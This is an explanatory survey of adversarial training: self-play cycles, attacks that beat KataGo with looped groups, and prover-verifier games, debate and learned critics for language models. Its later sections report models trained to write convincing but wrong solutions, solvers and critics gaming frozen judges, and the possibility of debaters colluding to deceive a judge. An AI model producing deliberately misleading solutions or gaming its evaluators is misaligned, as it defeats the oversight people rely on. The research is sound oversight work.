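The chess studies mostly tested networks on positions from human games and puzzles. But a network that learned by self-play may meet opponents unlike any it trained against, and a good explanation of its play should predict how it will play against them. In Go, researchers have found a program that beats professionals but loses nearly all its games to an opponent that a novice can beat.

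### When both sides keep changing

A player's win rate during training is hard to interpret. If two players learn by competing with each other and each wins about half the games throughout, they may have improved at the same pace, stopped improving, or dropped old tactics and rediscovered them later. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless", because each score comes from a different set of opponents. The discriminator's scores in the astronomers' GAN were similarly uninformative.

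Cliff and Miller proposed a remedy in 1995. They were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, which means copying the most successful players with small random changes, generation after generation. Their method, "current individual versus ancestral opponents", works like this:

1. Save the best player on each side in every generation.
2. When the run is over, match each saved player from one side with its opponent of the same generation and with all earlier opponents. The pursuer from generation 5, for example, plays the evaders from generations 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.
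3. Draw the results as a grid, with one side's generations along each axis, and shade each square by the score.

For a run of 256 generations, this takes almost 33,000 pairings. If both sides have made steady progress, players win more easily the earlier their opponents are, so the shading changes smoothly. If they have gone through a regular cycle, the grid shows diagonal bands, because each player beats recent opponents, loses to those from a few generations earlier, and beats those from before that.

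Real plots are rarely so clear. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in published work. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten showed an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. None had regular bands. A rectangle appears in the patchwork when both sides keep their tactics for a while. In rock-paper-scissors, if one side switches to paper in generation 55 and the other keeps playing rock until generation 60, the first side wins every match between players from those generations.

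Some researchers had taken tartan patterns as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this with evolved players of rock-paper-scissors, where they knew what a cycle should look like. When two populations of 20 players cycled about once every 40 generations, bands appeared after image processing removed the noise. Irregular cycles produced tartan, but so did random drift in the players' tactics. Telling the two apart requires looking at what the players do. Cartlidge and Bullock did this by marking the generations in which the best players mostly chose paper or rock, which is easy in a game with three moves but much harder in Go.

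### Partners from other training runs

Players can also come to depend on whoever they trained alongside. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by repeating the same training several times with different random seeds, producing a pair of players each time. They then matched the first player from every run with the second player from every run and averaged each pair's combined reward over 100 games.

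If $\bar{D}$ is the average for players from the same run and $\bar{O}$ is the average for players from different runs, the proportional loss is

$$R=\frac{\bar{D}-\bar{O}}{\bar{D}}.$$

Lanctot and colleagues call the effect joint-policy correlation. They tested for it in a game of laser tag played on a grid. Each player sees only part of the map and earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. They also tested for it in two games without tagging, one where the players collect apples and one where both earn a point once both reach their destinations.

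| Game | Same run | Different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Collecting apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Reaching destinations | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(For the middle map, the two averages actually give a loss of 60.7 percent.) All the pairs had trained in the same way, so an unfamiliar partner alone removed a third or more of the reward in laser tag. The loss was greater on maps where the players saw a smaller share of what was going on. There was almost no loss in the other two games, presumably because those players had little need to respond to each other.

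The measure adds the two players' rewards, so it shows that each player's behaviour depended on its partner, but not who beat whom. In a game like Go, where one player's win is the other's loss, the sum would always be the same, so researchers would have to compare win rates instead.

Training with more varied partners removed most of the dependence. Lanctot and colleagues trained players at ten levels, each of which learned against a mixture of players from its own level and the levels below. The losses in laser tag fell to 5.5, 8.2 and 15.0 percent on the three maps. The combined reward within a run fell slightly on two maps and rose on the third, so the players lost little reward by training this way.

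These results matter for anyone who explains a player by inspecting it alone. Suppose they find that a laser-tag player always turns left at a certain wall. That could be a good move in general, or a habit that works only because its partner always comes from the left. The player's weights may look the same in both cases, but cross-play would reveal the difference.

### Three versions in a circle

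Suppose that a program has gone through three versions. Version 2 beats version 1 in 80 percent of games, version 3 beats version 2 in 80 percent, and version 1 beats version 3 in 80 percent. A cross-play table of the three checkpoints gives each version's win rate against the others:

| | Against version 1 | Against version 2 | Against version 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | – | 20% | 80% | 50% |
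| Version 2 | 80% | – | 20% | 50% |
| Version 3 | 20% | 80% | – | 50% |

Each new version clearly beat its predecessor, yet none is better than the others overall. AlphaGo Zero's 55 percent rule for replacing its best network would have accepted version 2, then version 3, and then an exact copy of version 1 as a further improvement.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separate this kind of circling from real progress. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the share of games that player $v$ wins against player $w$, minus one half. A game is transitive if every player has a rating $f$ that accounts for all the results:

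$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w).$$

A game is cyclic if each player's results average zero over all the players, so a player that beats some opponents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player game in which both sides have the same role and one's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

The ratings are easy to find for a small table. Because the cyclic part averages zero, a player's average $\phi$ over all $n$ players depends only on the transitive part. If the ratings are set to average zero,

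$$f(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\phi(v,w),$$

where a player's result against itself counts as zero. In the example, version 1 has −0.3 against version 2 and +0.3 against version 3, which gives it a rating of zero. The other two also have a rating of zero, so the results are entirely cyclic.

If version 3 instead beats version 1 in 80 percent of games, the ratings become −0.2, 0 and 0.2. Based on the ratings alone, version 3 should win 90 percent of its games against version 1, and each version should win 70 percent against the one before. The cyclic part is the difference between these predictions and the actual 80 percent in each pairing. It isn't zero, even though each version beats all the earlier ones, so a nonzero cyclic part doesn't by itself prove that the players have gone round in a circle.

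Self-play works well when a player that beats its latest opponent also beats the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this is an assumption, and that it fails in cyclic games. A cross-play table can't fully check the assumption because it covers only players that someone has trained. If the table includes only versions 1 and 2, version 2 looks stronger, but version 1 may be part of a cycle that includes players not yet trained.

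Average win rates also depend on which checkpoints are in the table. Adding a second copy of version 1 to the original three raises version 2's average to 60 percent and lowers version 3's to 40 percent, although neither version has changed.

The theorem doesn't cover GANs, because a generator and a discriminator have different roles. Researchers could still test saved generators against saved discriminators and look for bands in the results, as Cliff and Miller did with pursuers and evaders.

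### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mostly by self-play, with a network and a search like AlphaZero's. Even without the search, it plays about as well as top professionals.

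In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues began training opponents to beat KataGo, a project they describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They kept KataGo's weights frozen, as in the fresh-adversary audits. Each opponent began with random weights and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but its search could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. Because a random player loses every game against a strong one, training began against an early checkpoint of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions.

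The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. Training this opponent took only 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the same opponent lost all 1,000 games it played against this version.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the protected version and got a different attack. The new opponent lures KataGo into building a large group that loops round and connects to itself, then slowly surrounds it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. In one game they analysed, KataGo could have saved the group until move 189 with moves that a player with a few months'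 experience might have found.

The opponent took 14 percent as much computation to train as KataGo had. It won most games even when KataGo searched far more deeply than it needs to in order to beat people. A visit is one step of KataGo's search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
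| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

These games used KataGo without the passing rule, so the rule didn't cause its vulnerability. More search helped, but the last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The opponent is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it ranked at novice level. Its search assumed that its human opponents would play like KataGo, which put it at some disadvantage in these games, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

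This is a real version of the three-player circle. The opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and even weak human players beat the opponent. Wang and colleagues contrast this with *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), which they say argues that games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger. If that held here, a program as strong as KataGo should easily beat a novice.

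The weakness extends beyond one network and one sequence of moves. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method by studying the opponent's games, then used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Without further training, the opponent also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player at the opponent's level shouldn't win any games against these programs.

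### A few channels at layer 26

To find out why KataGo misjudges these groups, Wang and colleagues compared its activations on pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. In each pair, the group formed a closed loop in only one position. This difference had almost no effect on the score, and none on the best moves or on which groups were safe.

Layer 26 of the network has 256 channels, each a grid with one activation for every point on the board. In three such pairs, two or three of these channels changed across the whole board, and earlier layers showed no comparable change. The channels showed no unusual change in a fourth pair, a control in which the loop was already broken and the altered stone didn't affect it. When the researchers gave the same looped position to the original network and to a later one trained on such positions, the channels differed between the two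 networks.

This is only a partial explanation. The later network began to diverge clearly from the original at around layer 21, so Wang and colleagues say that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause. They also didn't change the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. The channels might detect that a group forms a loop, or they might only encode the mistaken conclusion that the group is safe. The channels differed less in the pair where the group was safe, which fits the second possibility slightly better.

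An intervention like the one Jenner and colleagues used on the chess network could help settle this. Researchers could copy the channels' activations from a position without a loop into the matching position with one. If KataGo's evaluation then reflected the danger, the channels would be helping to cause the mistake and not just a sign of it.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network may pass information about liberties from stone to stone along a group. If the group forms a loop, that information would return to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties again, making the group look much safer than it is. The activation study is compatible with this idea but doesn't test it.

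Comparing the paired positions required only one KataGo network, but finding the weakness required the new opponent. That opponent first trained against earlier checkpoints of KataGo because they were easier to beat. Wang and colleagues didn't know about the weakness before they trained the opponent, and someone probing KataGo for familiar Go concepts would have had no particular reason to look at loops.

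### Defences and new opponents

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with looped groups. By May 2023, the original opponent won only 5.9 percent of its games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the improved networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing looped groups. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97.3 to 55.8 percent. Retraining therefore made the opponent better against the improved networks but worse against the one it first learned to exploit.

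Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on looped positions, using its networks from December 2023 and May 2024. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. New attackers beat all three:

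| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row used a new trick, in which KataGo repeatedly and needlessly gives away two stones. The other attackers all captured looped groups. The loops differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but Tseng and colleagues say people would find them all about equally easy to deal with.

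The nine rounds also produced a cross-play table of checkpoints, much like Cliff and Miller's. With at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, and each attacker usually beat the earlier versions of KataGo. On an ancestral-opponent plot, this would look like steady progress on both sides.

The nine rounds only partly protected KataGo from an attacker that had taken no part in them. Tseng and colleagues started this attacker from a checkpoint saved early in the original attacker's training, so it wasn't entirely new, but it had played none of the improved versions except the last. After training with less than 5 percent of the computation that had gone into the defended program, it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits.

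The table could also mislead about three of the intermediate versions of KataGo, which seemed robust because the attackers trained against them did rather badly. The attacker from the ninth round later beat all three, even when those versions searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training, and that the three versions were no more robust than the last one.

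The transformer also lost, so a convolutional design isn't necessary for the weakness. Wu, KataGo's developer, had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, but it could still learn a local rule, so the result doesn't rule out Wu's mechanism. Even the original attacker, without retraining, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer. The transformer was a weaker player than KataGo, although it won two of three games against professionals. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits.

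*ResTNet* (2024) combines the two designs and reports a large drop in the original attacker's success rate, from 70.44 percent. But KataGo also became nearly immune to the original attacker before losing to retrained ones.

These defences still increased the compute needed to attack KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attacker took little compute. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how a 2026 network would do. Testing that would require training another attacker against the newer network.

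### What it means to understand a group

KataGo's play suggests that it has learned to estimate whether groups are safe, very accurately for most groups but badly for some with loops. This explains its moves better than saying that it understands the game, as people naturally say of a program that beats professionals. That broader explanation works in ordinary games, where looped groups are rare. But if KataGo understood which groups are safe, it would rescue a looped group that a novice could save, and it sometimes fails to.

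After further training on many examples, KataGo stopped losing to the attacks it had met, but it then lost to variations on them. It seems to have learned about particular kinds of loop without learning the general rule that would cover the rest. A person who has learned to watch for looped groups can recognise them when they are larger or in another part of the board. The losses after training are therefore stronger evidence that KataGo lacks a general understanding than a single systematic error would be, since a doctor can understand medicine and still misread a certain kind of scan.

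A low loss rate can be just as misleading. As the original attacker trained, it began to lose more often to an early checkpoint of KataGo while beating later ones. The early checkpoint didn't seem to recognise the trap, but it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group.

The error concerns one part of Go and doesn't show that KataGo's other judgements are equally narrow. But it limits what the probes for human concepts in AlphaZero can establish, because they relied on positions from human games. A similar probe for the safety of groups in Go might score very well on such positions even if the network misjudged nearly every looped group. A high score would show that the network tracks safety in positions that people usually reach. Predicting how it would play against an unusual opponent would require evidence from unusual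 positions.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because a player that only meets copies of itself may never explore certain positions. If each copy rates a looped group as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the mistake doesn't lose either copy any games during training. No one has tested this explanation directly, and they allow that the problem might lie in deep learning more generally. Training against varied opponents might help, as it did in laser tag.

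If self-play caused KataGo's weakness, explaining it does require looking at the training adversary, as the joint view would suggest. But that adversary was almost the same network, with the same blind spot, so its weights would add little to the explanation. A record of the training games would be more useful because it would show how rarely either copy tried to capture a looped group.

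## Does writing for a trained verifier produce text that people can check?

The opponents that beat KataGo exposed its mistakes, but nothing in their training made its moves easier to understand. Language models can write out their working, so researchers can reward a model for solutions that another model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model to convince a much smaller one, then asked people to check its solutions to maths problems.

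A readable solution might show that the answer is right, describe how the model reached it, or reveal something about what the model has learned. A student who copies an answer from a friend and then writes a clean proof of it has shown that the answer is right, but not how they got it. Kirchner and colleagues aim only to make answers checkable, and they define legibility as letting a reader verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it".

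### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a verifier

The prover is a language model that receives a problem and writes a solution ending in an answer. Its prompt assigns it either a helpful role, in which it should write convincing, correct solutions, or a sneaky role, in which it should write convincing but wrong ones. The verifier reads the problem and the solution, then scores the solution.

Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation. The problems were grade-school word problems, including about 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated. Half were for training the prover and half for training the verifier. Each round works like this:

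1. Collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. Train the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that it gives the correct one a higher score.
3. Freeze the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning, choosing its role at random for each problem.
4. Add some of the new prover's solutions to the collection, return both models to their original weights, and start the next round.

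The prover's reward depends on how a solution compares with others it wrote for the same problem in the same role. If $V'$ is the solution's score minus the average score of that group, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer fits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer doesn't fit the role,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\leq 0.\end{cases}$$

The helpful prover's role is to give correct answers, and the sneaky prover's is to give wrong ones. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions that score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the first is wrong. The average score is 0.5, and the rewards are −1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. The last two solutions are correct but each lose a full point because the verifier scored them below average. A wrong solution that scored 0.3 above average would have lost only 0.3.

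Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness ahead of correctness in the reward because, when they put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles. A verifier could then do well by recognising the style, without checking any maths. They measured this by training a very small classifier to tell which role had produced a solution. With convincingness first, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to guessing in the last. The roles stayed easy to tell apart when correctness came first.

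The prover and verifier affect each other less directly than a generator and a discriminator do. Each prover learns from a single frozen verifier, and each verifier learns from stored solutions. To explain how the final prover developed, researchers would need the verifier it trained against rather than thousands of checkpoints. If they had kept the stored solutions, they could train a similar verifier again.

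### How hard the verifier is to fool

In early rounds, the sneaky prover soon learned to write wrong solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. In later rounds this took more training. But the two roles share one set of weights, so the delay might have come from the shared weights rather than a better verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new provers, with only the sneaky role, against frozen verifiers from each round. This resembles a fresh-adversary audit, except that the new provers started from a pretrained model rather than random weights. They tried three attacks, each with a different kind of reward. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood every attack after the first round, for up to 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. As with Abadi and Andersen's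 retrained Eves, an attack that fails doesn't rule out a better one.

The size of the verifier also affected what the prover wrote. With a verifier ten times smaller than in the main experiments, training was unstable and the prover produced repetitive nonsense. In one sample, it answered a question about a father's age with an amount in dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size, though they may also have used poor training settings.

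### What people can check in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer, worked through the same question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

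In the main study, 75 people judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and made almost 16,000 judgements. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds of training progressed. They judged the final prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, although the final prover solved many more problems.

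The original model had already learned from mathematics written by people, so its solutions were legible before the game began. The game kept them legible and made them more accurate, but didn't make them easier to check. That is still useful, because training a prover only for correct answers made its solutions harder to check.

The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge. An early one contained an error that is easy to spot, 45 + 90 = 110. A later one calculated how much two flatmates would each pay for paint to cover 1,150 square feet of walls, at 400 square feet per gallon. It added the areas correctly but gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and each flatmate's share came to \$100 instead of \$75. When GPT-4 rated short portions of such solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds but the lowest stayed very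 low, which is consistent with one wrong step in mostly sound text.

However, the human results for the sneaky prover come from a pilot study with only ten people. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness might explain why they did worse on later ones. The same pilot tested a version of the game without roles, which rewarded the prover only for high scores. The verifier became more robust in that version, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. If a better study found the same, it would mean a verifier can become hard to fool without the solutions becoming easier for people to check.

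The main study is fairly good evidence that this training helps people check solutions from a prover trained to be correct, but the pilot suggests that people could do worse with a prover trained to mislead. Showing people the verifier's score alongside the solution might help, because the verifier has trained on sneaky solutions and they haven't, but Kirchner and colleagues didn't test this.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

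Training with the game makes answers more legible but less accurate than training only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the game achieved about half the improvement of correctness-only training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at about 60 percent for the game and 80 percent for correctness-only training.

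Some of the loss in accuracy may occur because the prover has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to turn its working into a readable justification. Kim and Lee did this by training a solver for correctness alone, freezing it, and training a translator to rewrite its solutions. A sneaky translator, which also received the true answer, tried to write convincing solutions that reached a different answer. As before, a smaller verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

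Kim and Lee prove a theorem about an idealised version of this game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translators then respond as well as they can. The game is at equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- The translator always gives the same final answer as the solver.
- The verifier fully accepts every translation whose answer is right.
- The verifier fully rejects every text whose answer is wrong.

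The solver doesn't have to be right. If it makes a mistake, the translator repeats the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it.

The proof assumes that the translators can write any text and that a perfect verifier is available. It also assumes that the reward always favours text that fits the translator's role and, among such texts, favours the most convincing. Real networks are more limited, and the experiments used a different reward, which, for instance, penalised the faithful translator for making a wrong answer convincing.

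A more basic limitation is that the theorem treats a solution as correct whenever its final answer is correct. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would satisfy the conditions by comparing answers, even if the translator wrote only a number. The translator needs to explain its answer only if the verifier can't find the answer alone, which the theorem doesn't assume. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation. This might be another reason their largest verifier led to solutions that were hard to read.

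For their experiments, Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, as the solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They trained on 16,000 grade-school problems for eight rounds and tested on 1,024 others:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained in a similar way to the 2024 game | 22.3% |

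The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so separating the two tasks lost almost no accuracy. But keeping the answer was easy, because the prompt included the solver's final answer and instructed the translator to end with it. The single prover's score probably exaggerates the tax. Its training stopped at the fourth round, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that it may have done badly because it couldn't reason through the problem before writing its proof. The translator could work from the solver's reasoning.

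Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. In their example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. The translation from the last round correctly calculates today's loans as 126, then gives the total as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer.

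To tell which answer is right, a reader has to notice that the question asks for the total and supply the missing sum. That isn't difficult here, but in a harder problem the missing step might be the one that most needs checking. This is only one example, but it shows that a shorter solution isn't always easier to check.

### Two models before a judge

Debate trains models to argue against each other, usually for different answers, while a judge decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. They hoped a judge could recognise a flaw when an opponent pointed it out, even if the judge wouldn't have found it alone.

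Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested this on questions about short stories. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model with access to the story argued for different answers. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only their arguments and the passages they quoted. During training, the researchers sampled two versions of a speech at each turn, continued the debate from both, and used the judge's final confidence as the reward. They kept the judge's weights fixed.

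After this self-play training, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than before. It didn't improve when the researchers trained a "consultant", a model that argues for one answer without an opponent. The table gives the average accuracy over all the checkpoints they tested:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
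| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| Two debaters who could reply to each other | 77% |

Most of the difference in the judge's accuracy between one consultant and a debate came from reading both sides. Replies seem to have mattered little, since the judge was just as accurate on single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply. This counts against the original argument for debate, which relies on models exposing each other's mistakes.

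The opponent may have been more useful during training. By the end, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as at the start. Consultants came to quote less, although that trend was barely significant, and mostly repeated their earlier quotations. The debaters that persuaded the trained judge most often also did best with a different, untrained judge, and the correlation between the two sets of win rates was 0.98. For consultants, it was only 0.51, so they had probably learned to exploit quirks of one judge. The results from Arnesen and colleagues are therefore some evidence that an opponent encourages arguments that others can check.

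Later results are mixed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate worked best of the four at a given gap in skill, but all four worked less well as the stronger model improved. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

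*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate leads people, but not weaker AI models, to correct their judgments. If this holds more generally, experiments with AI judges could underestimate how much debate helps people.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a judge stays accurate as models learn to persuade it. They trained one model from Google's Gemini 2.5 family both to solve competition-style maths problems and to criticise the solutions. The judge, a weaker model that was kept frozen, voted eight times on each solution. The model was rewarded as solver with the share of votes in the solution's favour, and as critic with the rest. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the true answers less and less during training, because the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding the critic kept the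 judge's performance stable for much longer.

The critic modestly raised the solver's peak accuracy, from 72.6 percent to 74.7 percent. Training with the true answers reached 77.3 percent. The judge's stability matters more than the gain in accuracy, since in many tasks nobody has the true answers or would know when to stop training.

But the critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain a complicated mistake. Kenton and colleagues describe similar work by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* also raises the possibility that two advanced debaters might work together to deceive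 the judge, much as CycleGAN's translators cooperated despite their discriminators.

### Whether the text describes the model's reasoning

The rewards in the prover-verifier games and in Kenton and colleagues' debates depend on the final answer, a verdict on the text, or both. None of them measures whether a solution describes how the model reached its answer, so a model could earn full reward for a neat argument unrelated to that process.

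In the 2024 game, the prover writes its working before its answer, so the working can influence the answer. (The critic in Liu and colleagues' system gives its rationale only after its mark.) Researchers could test whether it does by changing a number halfway through a solution and letting the frozen prover continue. If the answer changed to match, the prover would have been using the written working, whereas an unchanged answer must have come at least partly from elsewhere. Kirchner and colleagues don't report such a test.

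Separating the solver from the translator weakens the connection between the solver's reasoning and the text people read. The translator is instructed to keep the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on whether it keeps the final answer. The translator could replace a confused derivation with a tidy one, and the reader would never know. Kenton and colleagues' models also reason in a hidden section before writing the text that the judge reads.

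Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning directly could teach the model to hide its intentions. Training only the explanation reduces that risk and preserves accuracy, but the explanation is then better evidence that the answer is right than of how the model found it.

These solutions reveal even less about what the model has learned. In the 2024 game, the same weights produce both the helpful and the sneaky solutions. Someone who read only the helpful ones would see no sign that the network could also write wrong solutions that people mistake for correct ones. Researchers studying robust image classifiers examined whether adversarial training changed the classifiers' internal features, but Kirchner and colleagues, like Kim and Lee, studied only what their models wrote.

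Researchers could freeze the 2024 prover and train a probe to predict the correct answer from its activations while it writes a sneaky solution. If the probe succeeded on new problems, and did better than one trained on the verifier's activations for the same text, the prover's activations would probably contain the correct answer while it wrote a different one. The test would be less informative for Kim and Lee's sneaky translator, because its prompt already includes the correct answer.

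## What can be said of language models trained against learned critics?

In the prover-verifier games, the verifier stayed frozen while the prover learned. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 train both models together, which makes their setup much closer to a GAN's. Some of the new critics also produce written predictions of what is wrong with an answer. These are far easier to read than a discriminator's score, but they don't necessarily explain what the other model learned.

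### From gradients to rewards

A language model can't learn from its critic's gradient as an image generator does, because it chooses whole words, which can't be changed by a tiny amount. Training therefore uses the critic's judgement as a reward. The model being trained (the writer) produces several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) traces this solution to text GANs of 2017.

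Some self-play methods can create a similar game without a separate critic. They train a language model to prefer reference answers to answers from its own earlier versions. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these methods amount to a contest between the model and an implicit reward that separates the two kinds of answer.

Using rewards instead of gradients makes it easier to retrace how the trained model developed. Unlike a GAN's generator, a writer receives only scores from its critic, so a log of its answers and their scores contains everything the critic contributed. In one of Damani and colleagues' experiments, the writer produced eight answers to each of 22,000 problems, and a log of those 176,000 short texts and their scores is less than a gigabyte. Anyone with the log, the starting weights and the settings could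 repeat the writer's training without the critic. Explaining why the critic gave those scores would still require the critic or the notes it wrote.

### Four critics and what ties them to the truth

A critic that learned only from the writer's output could come to reward almost anything, so each system ties its critic to something outside the pair. Liu and colleagues trained a mathematics solver against a critic that grades slices of its reasoning. *RLAC* (2025) trained models to write short biographies and computer programs. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, and Damani and colleagues worked on bug fixes, stories and number puzzles.

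| Task | What the critic outputs | What ties it to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes or no for each slice of reasoning | Correct final answers and reference solutions |
| Biographies and programs | One fact or test that the answer may fail | An outside check of that fact or test |
| Medical answers | A list of criteria with points | Criteria written by experts |
| Bug fixes, stories and puzzles | The probability that an output is a demonstration | An outside check of the answer, and the demonstrations |

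Liu and colleagues' slices are up to about 320 tokens long, or a few short paragraphs. Much longer slices nearly always contained a mistake, so the critic would have rejected almost all of them. Before the joint training, the critic learned the marking format from examples written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The full method raised a 7-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 54.0 to 61.3 percent.

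*RLAC* starts from the problem that a good answer has to meet many criteria at once, and checking them all is expensive. Let $R(a,c)$ be 1 if answer $a$ meets criterion $c$, and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is fully correct only if

$$\min_{c}R(a,c)=1,$$

so it's enough to check the criterion most likely to fail. Finding that criterion is the critic's task. For a biography, one round goes like this:

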